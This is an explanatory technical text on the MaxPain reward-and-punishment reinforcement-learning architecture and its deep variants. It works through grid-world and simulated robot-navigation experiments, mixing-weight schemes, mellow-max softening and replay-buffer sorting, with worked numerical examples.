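Calculation shows what a MaxPain agent does once its pain table is complete. But the agent starts with an empty table and has to fill it by receiving punishments, and the final values do not show how many collisions occur during learning or whether the agent reaches its goal in that time. Researchers have studied this in small simulated worlds, where an agent can crash thousands of times without damaging any hardware.

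### The 2017 experiments

Elfwing and Seymour tested their algorithm in a grid world and in a delayed version of the mountain car, a standard benchmark. The abstract of *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* reports better performance in these tasks, and in particular a substantial improvement in early exploration and learning, which led to much "safer" behaviour. The abstract gives no figures for the size of these improvements.

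In the usual mountain car problem, a car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the hill to its right. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car first has to back up the opposite slope to gain momentum, which makes the task a test of foresight. At each step the agent observes the car's position and speed and chooses to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast.

The usual mountain car rewards would not suit MaxPain. The car receives −1 on every step until it reaches the flag, and MaxPain would count all of this as pain, so the reward table would stay at zero. Because the worst outcome is never reaching the flag, almost every pain value would settle at −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100 with a discount factor of 0.99. The exceptions would be states where the car is already moving so fast that it reaches the flag whatever the agent does. Q-learning works well with the same rewards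 because its best-case values reflect the number of steps left, and are about −9.6 ten steps from the flag. The delayed version presumably moves the feedback to the end of an attempt, which would remove the penalty on every step.

The gain in early learning may arise because the pain table starts to guide the agent sooner than the reward table does. The reward table contains only zeros until the agent first reaches its goal, but an untrained agent usually hits something before then. The min then passes the pain from each early collision back to the moves that led to it.

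### Punishment without a goal reward

A task that has punishments but no rewards isolates this early phase. Wang and Uchibe ran one in 2024, in the U-shaped maze for which they had calculated the exact pain values. The agent started to the left of the inner wall, and the goal was to the right. Each collision brought a penalty of 0.1. Reaching the goal ended the episode but gave no reward.

One learner used the max and preferred the actions with the highest values, as Q-learning does. The other used the min with the pain-avoiding policy. The min learner reached the goal quickly in the first episodes, then found two safe cells and stayed there for long periods. The max learner wandered almost at random throughout. The min learner also collected more reward, which in this task can only mean that it hit fewer walls.

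The starting values may explain why the agent quickly finds a goal that gives no reward. If both tables begin at zero, the min soon makes most actions the agent has tried look bad, since a wall is within reach from every cell. Untried actions still have a value of zero, so they look safest, and the agent keeps moving into new territory until it happens on the goal. In the max learner's table, harmless actions stay at zero even after the agent has tried them, so it wanders.

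The same preference for untried actions makes the early phase less safe than it sounds. Driving into a section of wall that the agent has never touched also has a value of zero, so the agent rates it above a familiar move through open space until it has hit that section once. A pain table that starts at zero therefore favours quick exploration over avoiding collisions.

The backup also explains why the min learner later gave up on the goal. Nothing can hurt the agent after the episode ends, so entering the goal has a pain value of 0, better than any other move in the maze. But the min passes back only the value of the worst action in each cell, so it hides good options from a distance, just as the max hides bad ones. A cell next to the goal still gets the low value of its most painful action, and two steps away, the agent's pain values don't reflect the safe exit.

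A safe cell protects the agent from its own random moves. Beside a wall, a random choice among the five actions has a one-in-five chance of causing a collision. The safest cells are two cells further from the wall, so the agent would have to move three times in the same direction to collide, and it will normally turn back before then.

Wang and Uchibe report only one run of each learner. The exact values predict both the retreat to the safe cells and the max learner's aimless behavior, so those results do not depend much on luck. They do not predict how quickly the min learner first found the goal, and a different random start might have changed that result. The max learner was also a weak baseline because, unlike an ordinary Q-learning agent, it received no reward for reaching the goal.

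### When the environment changes

Both tables can also be wrong if the world has changed since the agent filled them. *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025), a bioRxiv preprint, examines this case in grid worlds by comparing a single learner with a modular one, which has separate parts for pleasure and pain and uses a max for one and a min for the other. The modular learner did better in environments that changed over time. The proposed explanation is that separate parts can raise some values and lower others at the same time without interference. The abstract reports no effect sizes.

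The two-route problem illustrates this interference. If there is no pit at B at first, the agent learns to take the short route. Then the reward for reaching the goal at B rises from +1 to +2, and at the same time a pit worth −1 opens next to it. After the agent has experienced both changes, Q-learning raises its value for the short route from 0.9 to 1.8, and the pit has no effect on that value. SARSA combines both changes into one number that depends on how often the agent slips. MaxPain raises the reward value to 1.8 and lowers the pain value to −0.9, so each table records one of the changes in full.

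MaxPain adapts better to a new hazard than to the removal of an old one. Suppose the goal still gives a reward of +1 and the pit closes again. The pain value of the short route stays at −0.9 until the agent steps where the pit used to be, which it has learned to avoid. With equal weights and softmax at η = 5, it fell into the open pit about once in 1,300 trips, so it now steps there just as rarely. With a step size of 1, one harmless visit corrects the value at B, but the agent still takes the detour most of the time for hundreds of trips after the pit closes. With a step size of 0.1, each visit removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

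Changing the mixing weight can avoid this problem. The preprint includes a similar "mood-like" mechanism, which shifts control between the pain and pleasure systems so that the agent can adapt quickly without relearning its values. In the two-route problem, raising w from 0.5 to 0.95 gives the short route the higher score, 0.81 against about 0.77. An agent whose mood improved after a run of painless trips could switch to the short route immediately.

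However, mood is a crude guide because it reflects the agent's recent experience, not whether the pit is still open. If the pit is still open, the same agent at w = 0.95 takes the short route on 55% of its trips and falls about once in 270 trips, nearly five times as often as before. But it also finds out nearly five times sooner if the pit has closed. Whether the change in mood helps depends on how often painless trips mean that the danger has passed.

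The modular learner in the preprint's comparison also differs in two ways at once, because it has a second set of values and uses a min. Other work suggests that the second set may help by itself. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) studied grid worlds where an agent had to satisfy several internal needs, comparable to hunger and thirst. One agent had a separate Q-learning module for each need and chose the action with the highest total Q-value across modules. The other used a deep Q-network, a single neural network that estimates Q-values for all needs together. The modular agent learned faster, coped better with disturbances and needed less hand-coded exploration, although none of its modules was designed to predict the worst case.

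The proposed explanation is that the modules favor different actions. When one module's need determines the action, the agent goes to places the other modules would not have chosen, and those modules learn from the experience. MaxPain can benefit in the same way, because when the reward module leads the agent along a wall, the pain module gets experience it would otherwise avoid.

Lin and colleagues tested their learners on Pac-Man, with a reward distribution that changed randomly from one stage to the next. Their Split Q-learning models, which keep two streams but take the max in both, adapted better than the single-table methods, while MaxPain performed poorly. This result is less favourable to using the min in a changing world and suggests the opposite of what the preprint found.

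The Pac-Man result does not isolate the effect of the min either. Several of the split models multiply their old values by a factor below 1 at each update, so they gradually forget, which helps when what they learned earlier no longer applies. MaxPain has no such factor. A fairer test would give both methods the same forgetting rate and the same separate streams, and change only the operator in the pain update.

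### A safe goal and a risky one

*Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning* (Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed small-world comparison that includes MaxPain. The grid worlds measured 20 by 20 squares. A wide passage led to a goal with a reward of 1, and a narrow passage branched off it to a goal with a reward of 2. Hitting a wall carried a penalty of 1 and left the agent where it was. The team ran every learner 50 times in each of five mazes, with 500 episodes per run.

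The team compared MaxPain with a SARSA learner and with its own model, OVaRLAP, which was designed to imitate the striatum, where one type of neuron responds to rises in dopamine and another to dips. OVaRLAP has two sets of weights, one that learns when an outcome is better than predicted and one that learns when it is worse. MaxPain instead splits learning by whether the outcome itself is positive or negative. OVaRLAP has no worst-case backup. Like SARSA, it computes one prediction error, which it bases on the difference between its two values.

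With OVaRLAP, the agent learns about danger at a distance through generalisation. OVaRLAP represents each square by the activity of 900 artificial neurons. Neighbouring squares produce similar activity, so when the agent hits a wall, the values of nearby squares fall too, including squares it has never visited. MaxPain's backup can spread information about danger only along moves the agent has made.

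The learners differed in when they were safe and in what their safety cost:

| | SARSA | MaxPain | OVaRLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall hits in the first episodes | Many | As many as SARSA | Fewest |
| Wall hits late in training | About the same as OVaRLAP | Fewest | About the same as SARSA |
| Steps to a goal, early | More than OVaRLAP | More than OVaRLAP | Fewest |
| Steps to a goal after 100 episodes | Similar | Similar | Similar |
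| Reward per step | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| Low values on the way to the better goal | None | Grew and never disappeared | Appeared early, gone by episode 500 |

The relative results stayed the same when the team randomised the starting position. At the very beginning, while its pain table was still at zero, MaxPain was no safer than SARSA, which qualifies the 2017 abstract's claim about early learning. Its wall hits then fell quickly, and it ended with very few.

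### Why the risky goal stayed unattractive

The final pain values explain MaxPain's low collision count. Fujita and colleagues gave pain a discount factor of 0.5, compared with 0.95 for reward. By the same reasoning as in the U-shaped maze, hitting a wall has a worst-case value of −1 / (1 − 0.5) = −2. Moving to a square beside a wall has a value of −1, and moving to a square one step further from the wall has a value of −0.5.

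The agents chose moves by softmax with the equivalent of η = 2. If an agent has a wall on one side and the neighbouring squares have equal reward values, MaxPain hits the wall on 2.8% of its moves and steps away from it on 56%, once its pain values have settled. A learner that assigns −1 to hitting the wall and 0 to the other moves, roughly as SARSA does, hits it on 4.3% and steps away on 32%. Because MaxPain steps away more often, it also spends less time beside walls.

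In a narrow passage, the agent cannot step away from the walls. If every square in the passage touches a wall, entering it has a pain value of −1, compared with −0.5 for staying in the middle of a passage three squares wide. If the two goals are equally far away and the agent would walk straight to either one, the better goal adds 0.95ⁿ to the reward value, where n is the number of steps left. This outweighs the narrow passage's extra pain of 0.5 only when n is 13 or less.

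The pain discount of 0.5 matters a great deal. If both tables used 0.95, the pain values would be −19 beside a wall and −18.05 one square out. That difference, also 0.95, would cancel the attraction of the better goal unless the agent was already next to it. With the shorter pain horizon, the agent could still reach the risky goal from moderate distances, but the barrier remained.

The measurements fit this account. After 100 episodes, the agents took similar numbers of steps per episode. MaxPain received fewer penalties but also the least reward per step, so it must have ended more of its episodes at the goal worth 1. Fujita and colleagues attribute the difference to the low values that persisted on the way to the better goal.

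Whether MaxPain or SARSA did better depends on how bad a collision is. With a penalty of 1 per wall hit, SARSA did better, because it earned more reward per step even though it hit more walls. An engineer who considers a collision much worse than that might still choose MaxPain. But the engineer could also raise SARSA's penalty, and these experiments do not show how SARSA would have compared then, because every learner faced the same penalty.

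OVaRLAP reached a different balance because it can learn that a place it has learned to avoid is safe. After five episodes, it had low values along the walls and a barrier in front of the better goal. The agent then walked near the walls without hitting them, and the values rose again because the outcomes were better than predicted. Fujita and colleagues call this discrimination. In MaxPain, walking past a wall without harm doesn't change the pain value of hitting it, so the barrier remains.

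The team also tested how the learners adapt when a danger disappears, as in the closed pit example but on a larger scale. They trained the agents with painful walls for 500 episodes, then made the walls harmless and tracked the average value of the wall squares. OVaRLAP unlearned the old danger faster than both SARSA and MaxPain. It can learn about many walls from a few harmless contacts, while agents with tables have to test each wall again.

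Generalisation can also go wrong. When Fujita and colleagues made the agent generalise more widely, its performance improved up to a point, then declined. In a separate maze without pain, they switched off learning from worse-than-expected outcomes and added noise to the network's fixed connections. Over 40,000 steps, the agent came to assign its highest value to squares far from any goal. Neither change had this effect alone. The two sides of OVaRLAP correct each other's overestimates, so when one is damaged, the other's overestimates go uncorrected.

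### Another account of the 2017 backup

The equations for this comparison also give evidence about how the original algorithm chose its worst next action. Fujita and colleagues modified some parts of MaxPain, such as the weighting of the tables, but state that their update rules match those of the original study. Their pain update backs up the pain value of the next action with the lowest combined value, as Lin and colleagues had described. Their reward update uses the action the agent takes next, as in SARSA.

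Two groups that implemented MaxPain as a baseline therefore agree, which makes it more likely that the 2017 algorithm used the combined value. If so, only Wang and Uchibe's later versions, which take the minimum over the pain values alone, let an engineer safely reweight pain after training.

The difference hardly affects the results in Fujita and colleagues' mazes. When the agent is next to a wall, hitting the wall is much more painful than any other move and brings no extra reward, so that move has both the worst pain value and the lowest combined value.

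### From squares to sensors

Small worlds make it easier to find out why an algorithm behaves as it does, because the correct values are often known exactly and a researcher can change one operator while keeping everything else the same. For this reason, Wang and Uchibe returned to grid worlds in 2026 to test klDMP, a version of MaxPain in which the reward and pain sides influence each other's learning.

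Simulated trials are also quick to repeat. Fujita and colleagues' main comparison took 125,000 episodes for each learner, which would take a real robot 87 days of continuous driving at one minute per episode. One run of 500 episodes would take more than eight hours, and most of the collisions would come near the start, when MaxPain hit as many walls as SARSA. A real robot may break in a collision that would only lose a simulated agent a point, so its first few episodes matter far more than their share of an average over 500.

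The U-shaped maze and Fujita and colleagues' mazes also have no accidents. Every move does what the agent intends, so it hits a wall only when it chooses to drive into one. A real robot also skids, misreads its sensors and meets people who step into its path. The min does not guard against such accidents, so the grid-world results may overstate how well it would work on a real robot.

These tests may be too harsh in another respect. A 20 by 20 grid has at most 400 squares, and an agent can visit each of them many times. A robot with ten distance sensors, each rounded to ten levels, could face ten billion different readings. It could never fill a table of that size, so it needs a neural network that applies what it learns from one reading to similar ones. After a few collisions, such a network may recognise walls the robot has never touched, which a MaxPain agent with a table cannot do. The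 network may also predict pain in harmless places, as OVaRLAP did in its first episodes, and because of the min, MaxPain lacks OVaRLAP's way of correcting those predictions through safe experience.

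## Robot experiments with Deep MaxPain

Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe replaced MaxPain's tables with neural networks in a 2018 conference paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning by Parallelizing Reward and Punishment Using the MaxPain Architecture*. They developed the method further in *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning from Reward and Punishment for Robot Navigation*, published in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2021. Deep MaxPain (DMP) keeps the max for reward and the min for pain, but combines the two sides differently. Later versions build on this design and reuse its mazes.

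### From tables to networks

The standard neural-network version of Q-learning is the deep Q-network, or DQN. It takes the robot's sensor readings as input and gives one Q-value for each action. The robot saves every step in a replay buffer. During training, the program repeatedly draws a batch of saved steps and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between each prediction and its target. Deep MaxPain does this with two networks. The pain network minimises the average of

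[r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, a′) − Q⁻(s, a)]²

over the batch. The reward network minimises the same expression with r⁺, γ⁺ and a max.

A network's estimates always contain some error, and the min tends to select estimates that are too low, which make actions look worse than they are. Suppose all five actions in a state have the same true pain value, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the five is then about 0.12 too low on average. If this happens at every backup, with a discount factor of 0.9, the errors build up to about −1. The reward network and DQN have the opposite problem, because the max tends to select estimates that are too high. Deep MaxPain may therefore be even more pessimistic about danger than it would be with exact pain values.

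### The Turtlebot3 task

The Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi is a small wheeled robot with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Wang and Uchibe describe the task in their 2024 paper, which kept the experimental settings from 2021. The robot drives through three mazes in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and chooses among five directional actions. It receives a reward of +5 for reaching a red cylinder, which ends the episode, and −0.5 for each collision with a wall. All other steps give zero reward.

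The network combines lidar and camera data. Lidar measures distance but not colour, so it gives the robot little help in telling the goal from an obstacle. The camera shows the red cylinder but indicates distance only indirectly.

One maze is U-shaped, one is T-shaped and the third has three rooms. They differ in how far ahead the robot has to plan, how many obstacles it meets and how obvious the safe path is. In the 2026 version of the task, Wang and Uchibe start the robot in a fixed region, facing a random direction. The studies measure the number of steps to the goal and the collision rate. Both measures are necessary because a robot can avoid collisions by circling in open space, or reach the goal quickly while scraping along every wall.

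### Mixing policies instead of values

The original MaxPain adds up the two Q-values of each action and chooses from the totals. Deep MaxPain first turns each set of Q-values into a softmax policy:

π⁺(a | s) ∝ exp(η⁺ Q⁺(s, a))

¬π⁻(a | s) ∝ exp(η⁻ Q⁻(s, a))

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities have to add up to one. Both η parameters are positive here, so the first policy favours rewarding actions and the second favours actions with the least negative pain values. The ¬ marks the second as the "flipped", pain-avoiding policy. The robot then acts on a mixture of the two:

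π(a | s) = w π⁺(a | s) + (1 − w) ¬π⁻(a | s)

This is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin at every step to decide which policy picks the action. (Wang and Uchibe's 2026 comparison table lists DMP under "value mixing", but this formula mixes probabilities.)

Mixing policies instead of values limits how much the scale of the pain values affects a robot's behavior. Suppose a robot can cut a corner, with a reward value of 4.5 and a pain value of −1, or take a wide turn, with values of 4 and −0.5. With equal weights, the two totals are the same, so an agent that mixes values takes each option half the time. If the pain values become ten times larger and the agent uses softmax with η = 5, it cuts the corner only once in about 77,000 choices, and the reward values hardly matter. An agent that mixes policies with the same η goes from cutting the corner 50% of the time to 46%. The pain-avoiding policy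 determines at most half of the choices, however large the pain values become.

A technical setting can cause a tenfold change of this kind. With a collision penalty of 0.5, raising the discount factor for pain from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the worst-case value beside a wall from −5 to −50. Mixing policies prevents such a choice from overriding the reward values. But if the pain values grew because the wall had become ten times as dangerous, the robot should stop cutting the corner, and mixing policies prevents that too. Doubling the pain values makes collisions count twice as much under value mixing, but in Deep MaxPain it only makes the pain-avoiding policy more deterministic.

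The mixture also behaves differently when the reward network predicts nearly the same value for every action. If the reward and pain values are summed, the choice then depends almost entirely on the pain values. In a policy mixture, the reward network instead produces a nearly random policy that still selects the action on a share w of the steps. If one of the five actions leads into a wall and w is 0.5, these random choices alone cause a collision on 10% of steps. The reward network's predictions are most likely to be this uniform early in training, before the robot has found the goal, which is a good reason to let the weight vary.

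### Letting the values set the weight

The 2021 paper introduced a weight, w, that depends on the state. It is set by comparing V⁺, the highest reward value of any action in the state, with |V⁻|, the size of the lowest pain value. In the hard-max form, if V⁺ is larger than |V⁻|, w is 1 and the reward-seeking policy picks the action. Otherwise, w is 0 and the pain-avoiding policy picks it.

The softmax form changes gradually. Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, follow the 2021 design and write it as

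w = exp(β V⁺) / [exp(β V⁺) + exp(β |V⁻|)]

where β sets how sharply the weight responds to the difference. As β increases, this approaches the hard-max rule. Two examples show how they differ:

| V⁺ | V⁻ | w, hard-max | w, softmax with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | −4.5 | 0 | 0.18 |

Early in training, the automatic weight favours the pain-avoiding policy near walls. V⁺ stays close to zero until the robot first reaches the goal, so a few collisions are enough to make |V⁻| larger than V⁺ there. The hard-max rule then uses only the pain-avoiding policy, which removes the random half of the fixed mixture, but the robot has to search for the goal with a policy that receives no reward for finding it.

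The weight measures danger by the worst case, so the pain-avoiding policy takes control beside a wall even if the robot steers perfectly. It moves the robot away until |V⁻| drops below V⁺. How far the robot has to move depends on the discount factors, which were 0.99 for reward and 0.9 for pain in the 2024 runs. If we treat the maze as a grid with exact values, |V⁻| is 5 beside a wall, 4.5 one cell further out and 4.05 two cells further out. V⁺ is 5 × 0.99ᵏ⁻¹ when the goal is k moves away. One cell further out, the reward-seeking policy therefore takes over when the goal is at most 11 moves away. Two cells further out, the limit is 21 moves, and each extra cell adds about ten more.

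The hard-max rule can also trap the robot between the two policies. Suppose a wide room leads into a corridor three cells across, and the goal is 15 moves from the first cell of the corridor. In the room, one move from the corridor and two cells clear of any wall, V⁺ is 4.30 and |V⁻| is 4.05, so the reward-seeking policy moves the robot into the corridor. In the middle cell of the corridor's first row, V⁺ is 4.34 and |V⁻| is 4.5, so the pain-avoiding policy moves it back out. If both policies always pick their best action, the robot moves between these two cells forever. It is stuck like the frozen agent in the two-route problem, even though the Turtlebot3 has no action for standing still. The softmax rule with β = 1 gives the reward-seeking policy a weight of 0.56 in the room and 0.46 in the corridor, so the robot sometimes continues into the corridor and eventually gets through.

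### Matching the signals to the discount factors

Mixing policies removed the effect of scale from the choice of action, but comparing V⁺ with |V⁻| reintroduces it. Takahashi and colleagues warn that if the two signals differ greatly in size, the softmax weight may activate only one policy. The 2021 paper therefore includes a constraint that links the reward settings to the two discount factors.

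The maze settings fit a simple form of such a constraint, in which the largest possible pain value equals the goal reward. Both are 5. If the discount factor for pain were 0.99, |V⁻| would still be about 18 a hundred moves away from a wall. V⁺ can never exceed 5, so the pain-avoiding policy would control the robot everywhere in the maze. To keep the two values equal with this longer pain horizon, an engineer would have to raise the goal reward to 50 or cut the collision penalty to 0.05.

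Kobayashi (2021), in *Hyperbolically-Discounted Reinforcement Learning on Reward-Punishment Framework*, offsets this build-up of repeated signals by multiplying each reward by 1 minus the average discount factor. This puts values and rewards on the same scale when the signals are continuous. In the Turtlebot3 mazes, it would upset the balance between pain and reward, because the robot can hit a wall repeatedly but reaches the goal only once. The largest pain value would shrink from 5 to 0.5 and the goal's value from 5 to 0.05, so pain would outweigh reward ten to one.

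Even when the constraint holds, it only makes the largest values comparable. It doesn't determine how many extra steps a robot should take to avoid a collision. In this design, the discount factors determine that number, as the distances of 11 and 21 moves show. If both factors were 0.9, the reward-seeking policy would take over only where the goal was about as close as the nearest wall.

### How Deep MaxPain compared with DQN

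Wang and Uchibe credit MaxPain, Deep MaxPain and softDMP with faster early learning, safer exploration and more efficient use of data, particularly in robot navigation. Their summary is qualitative, and they themselves worked on the neural-network versions. They also describe how the pain network can help the reward network. Both learn from the same robot's experience, so avoiding walls changes the data the reward network learns from. A robot that spends less time stuck against walls may see more of the maze and reach the goal sooner.

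Different discount factors make one comparison with DQN harder to interpret. Wang and Uchibe ran both methods again in 2024 as baselines for softDMP, with five trials per method in each maze. Deep MaxPain used a discount factor of 0.99 for reward, while DQN used 0.9 for everything. From 40 moves away, the goal's discounted value is about 3.4 for Deep MaxPain and 0.08 for DQN. Near the goal, the lower factor gives DQN less reason to avoid collisions. One move from the cylinder, a one-step delay reduces the value of the goal by 0.5, the same amount as the penalty for a collision. With a factor of 0.99, the delay would reduce it by only 0.05, so a DQN agent would take a detour of about ten steps to avoid hitting a wall.

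Some of DQN's collisions and long paths could therefore come from its horizon, and a second DQN with a discount factor of 0.99 would have tested this. Using two value functions has the advantage of allowing different horizons for reward and pain. But this doesn't require the worst-case backup, since a learner such as HRA, which takes the max for every component, could also use separate discount factors.

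The two Deep MaxPain networks also had different step sizes in these runs. In the U-maze and T-maze, the reward network used 0.025, the same as DQN, and the pain network used 0.001. Wang and Uchibe observed that the methods' relative performance was sensitive to such settings. A ranking based on one set of values, with five runs each, may not carry over to another robot or maze. In the 2024 experiment, though, the softened methods generally did better than both DQN and Deep MaxPain.

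### Continuous control

Deep MaxPain relies on a short list of actions. The pain network outputs one number for each of five actions, and finding the lowest, which marks the most painful action, is trivial. But a robot arm can move each joint by any amount within its range, so finding the most painful action would require a search at every backup.

*Reward-Punishment Actor-Critic Algorithm Applying to Robotic Non-grasping Manipulation* (Kobayashi, Aotani and colleagues, 2019) describes a different algorithm, RP-AC. As an actor-critic, it learns its policy directly, so it can work with continuous movements. It receives reward for progress on the task and punishment for risky states and actions. RP-AC uses the immediate reward and punishment in the formula that updates the policy, rather than combining the two value functions at a fixed ratio.

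Kobayashi and colleagues tested RP-AC on a pushing task. They found that an ordinary actor-critic failed to learn the task because it put too much emphasis on safety, while RP-AC succeeded at the same level of safety. Here the single-signal learner was too cautious, whereas the usual argument for a second signal is that such a learner is too reckless. Excessive caution could arise if every movement carries some risk and the reward comes only after a successful push, because a robot that has not yet succeeded then does best by hardly moving. With separate signals, the punishment doesn't cancel out the first small rewards.

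Takahashi and colleagues tested the same framework on a real robot, which has three fingers with three joints each and learns to turn a valve. It has two value functions and two policies, which it combines with the softmax weight. However, its punishment policy is trained to keep punishment low, and its punishment value function, V⁻, has no worst-case backup. So as the robot learns to avoid punishment, V⁻ rises towards zero and the weight shifts to the reward side. In Deep MaxPain, by contrast, the exact V⁻ beside a wall stays the same however well the robot drives.

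The study tested whether the robot would benefit from a new update rule. In ordinary learning, the size of an update is proportional to the prediction error. Under the new rule, it also depends on the current value, just as human perception of a change in brightness depends on how bright the light already was. Updates to the reward and punishment values are each strongest when that value is close to zero. For reward, this should speed up the start of learning. For punishment, it should keep the robot reducing punishment even when little remains.

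In simulation, with 20 runs per condition, applying the rule to punishment alone gave the best results. Punishment fell further from about episode 4,000, and reward rose faster as well. On the real robot, the team applied the rule to both signals and trained five models with it and five without. Each model then made ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the valve ended within 45 degrees of its target. Models trained with the new rule succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts, and those trained with the standard rule in 35. This difference could easily be chance, especially with only five models on each side. The robot also received slightly more punishment during training with the new rule.

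This experiment does not show whether separate signals help, because both groups of models had them, but it does illustrate the problem of signal size. The robot can earn up to about 3 points per step from the valve, while the punishment is only about 0.02 if all nine joints are half a radian from their starting position. With values of that size and β = 1, the softmax weight gives the reward policy 95% of the choices. Takahashi and colleagues had added a method that keeps the two policies similar, partly to reduce this problem. They suspect that the difference in scale stopped the method from working well and that the robot put reward first.

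### A weight that depends on context

In *Integrating Neural Pathways for Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, Ananth (2024) objects to the fixed temperature in the 2021 weighting, a parameter that determines how strongly the comparison of values affects the choice between pain and reward. Ananth argues that people never weigh the two in a fixed way, because the importance of each depends on what has happened before.

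The mixing weight changes whenever V⁺ or V⁻ changes, but it has no memory of earlier events. Suppose a robot skids on a wet floor and then gets the same camera image and lidar readings as it did on a dry floor an hour earlier. Both networks give the same values as before, so the weight is the same, even though the next turn is riskier.

Ananth proposes replacing the fixed temperature with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next and could become more cautious after a skid. He plans to compare it with MaxPain and an ordinary actor-critic, first in mazes with painful walls, then in mazes where the danger level changes and falling into a pit ends the attempt. The proposal contains no results. Ananth also credits MaxPain with better obstacle avoidance in real-world robotics but gives no measurements.

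The recurrent network would also need its own training signal. If it learned to maximise total reward, including penalties, an engineer who wanted collisions to matter more would have to retrain it, even though the predictions of reward and pain were still separate.

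## Softer and coupled versions: softDMP and klDMP

Ananth's proposal would change how Deep MaxPain weighs its two policies, whereas Wang and Uchibe kept the hard-max weighting and changed how the two networks learn. Their 2024 algorithm, softDMP, addresses two problems. First, the max and min operators each back up a single action and ignore the rest. Second, a robot that avoids pain stops collecting the experience needed to train its pain network. In June 2026 they followed it with klDMP, which couples learning on the reward and pain sides.

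### Between max and min

softDMP replaces both operators with mellow-max, which Asadi and Littman proposed in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning* (2016). For a state with n actions, the formula is

MM(Q) = (1/η) log[(1/n) Σ exp(η Q(s, a))]

where log is the natural logarithm. If η is positive, the exponential makes the high Q-values dominate the average, and if η is negative, the low ones dominate. Taking the log and dividing by η turns the result back into an ordinary Q-value. The robot at the wall had Q-values of −1, 0 and 0.5, which give:

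| η | Mellow-max of −1, 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|
| −∞ (min) | −1 |
| −100 | −0.989 |
| −10 | −0.890 |
| −1 | −0.366 |
| 0 (mean) | −0.167 |
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.391 |
| 100 | 0.489 |
| +∞ (max) | 0.5 |

softDMP uses a positive η for the reward network and a negative one for the pain network. The same two numbers also set how random the policies are. The pain-seeking policy is proportional to exp(η⁻Q⁻), and reversing the sign of η⁻ gives the pain-avoiding policy.

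Mellow-max never magnifies differences between Q-values, so its equations always have a single solution. Asadi and Littman show that a more obvious compromise, averaging the Q-values with softmax probabilities as weights, can magnify these differences, which breaks the convergence condition that the min satisfies. In a problem with two states and two actions, two sets of values solved the equations, and SARSA's estimates moved back and forth between them without converging.

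The formula also solves an optimisation problem, and klDMP builds on this fact. Suppose an agent can choose any policy π in a state, but pays a charge for departing from a uniform policy u that picks every action equally often. It tries to maximise

Σ π(a) Q(a) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ u)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ π(a) log[π(a)/u(a)], which is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they differ more. The best policy is softmax, and the highest total the agent can reach is the mellow-max. A large η makes the penalty small, so the agent can concentrate on the best action. The signs reverse on the pain side, where the pain-seeker minimises its value plus a similar penalty.

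### How far the softening goes

The mellow-max is at most log(n)/η below the max. With the Turtlebot3's five actions, the gap is at most 0.16 at η = 10, 0.016 at η = 100 and 0.0016 at η = 1,000. In mazes where the goal is worth 5, a single backup at η = 1,000 is practically a hard max. The gaps add up over many backups, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the total at η = 1,000 stays below 0.16 even on an endless path.

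A softer operator should make the pain network less likely to overestimate danger. In the earlier example of five equally painful actions, the error falls from about 0.12 with the hard min to 0.04 at η = −10. It hardly changes at η = −1,000, so η has to be much closer to zero to make a difference here.

### Sorting experience into two buffers

The second problem affects single-network learners too. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) describe how a DQN agent learns to avoid a disaster, fills its replay buffer with safe steps, forgets what it learned about the danger and repeats the disaster. A large penalty does not help once the relevant steps have left the buffer. Lipton and colleagues store the states that precede each disaster in a separate danger buffer. They then train a "fear model" on equal numbers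 of dangerous and safe states and use its predictions of danger to lower the agent's Q-learning targets.

Sorting experience by outcome is still common. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) store a simulated four-legged robot's safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers and draw a fixed proportion from each.

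softDMP sorts by the action instead. An experience goes into the pain buffer with probability

D = π⁻(a | s) / [π⁻(a | s) + π⁺(a | s)]

and into the reward buffer otherwise. Here π⁻ is the pain-seeking policy, so D is high for moves that a pain-seeker would make and a reward-seeker would not. Wang and Uchibe took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to tell real data from another network's imitations. softDMP does not have to train such a network because it can calculate the ideal answer from its two policies.

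Suppose the policies of the robot at the wall have these probabilities:

| Action | Pain-seeking policy | Reward-seeking policy | Chance of entering the pain buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive into the wall | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Turn left | 0.05 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Turn right, towards the goal | 0.05 | 0.80 | 6% |

If the robot drives into the wall on 2% of its visits, turns left on 28% and turns right on 70%, then collisions make up 2% of a shared buffer but about 15% of the pain buffer. The pain network therefore trains on collisions far more often, without the robot having any extra ones. Sorting cannot provide experience of a wall that the robot has never hit. It also has little effect at the start of training, when both policies are close to uniform and D is about one half for every action.

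Sorting by action has an advantage when outcomes depend partly on chance. On the ramp from the earlier example, one crossing in ten ends in a fall. Falls and safe crossings follow the same action, so at any given moment they have the same chance of entering softDMP's pain buffer, which preserves the one-in-ten ratio. If a program sorted crossings by outcome and drew half its training data from each buffer, the ramp would appear to cause a fall half the time. This exaggeration is tolerable in a fear model because an engineer can scale its warnings down, but it would make a Q-value wrong because a Q-value is meant to be an average.

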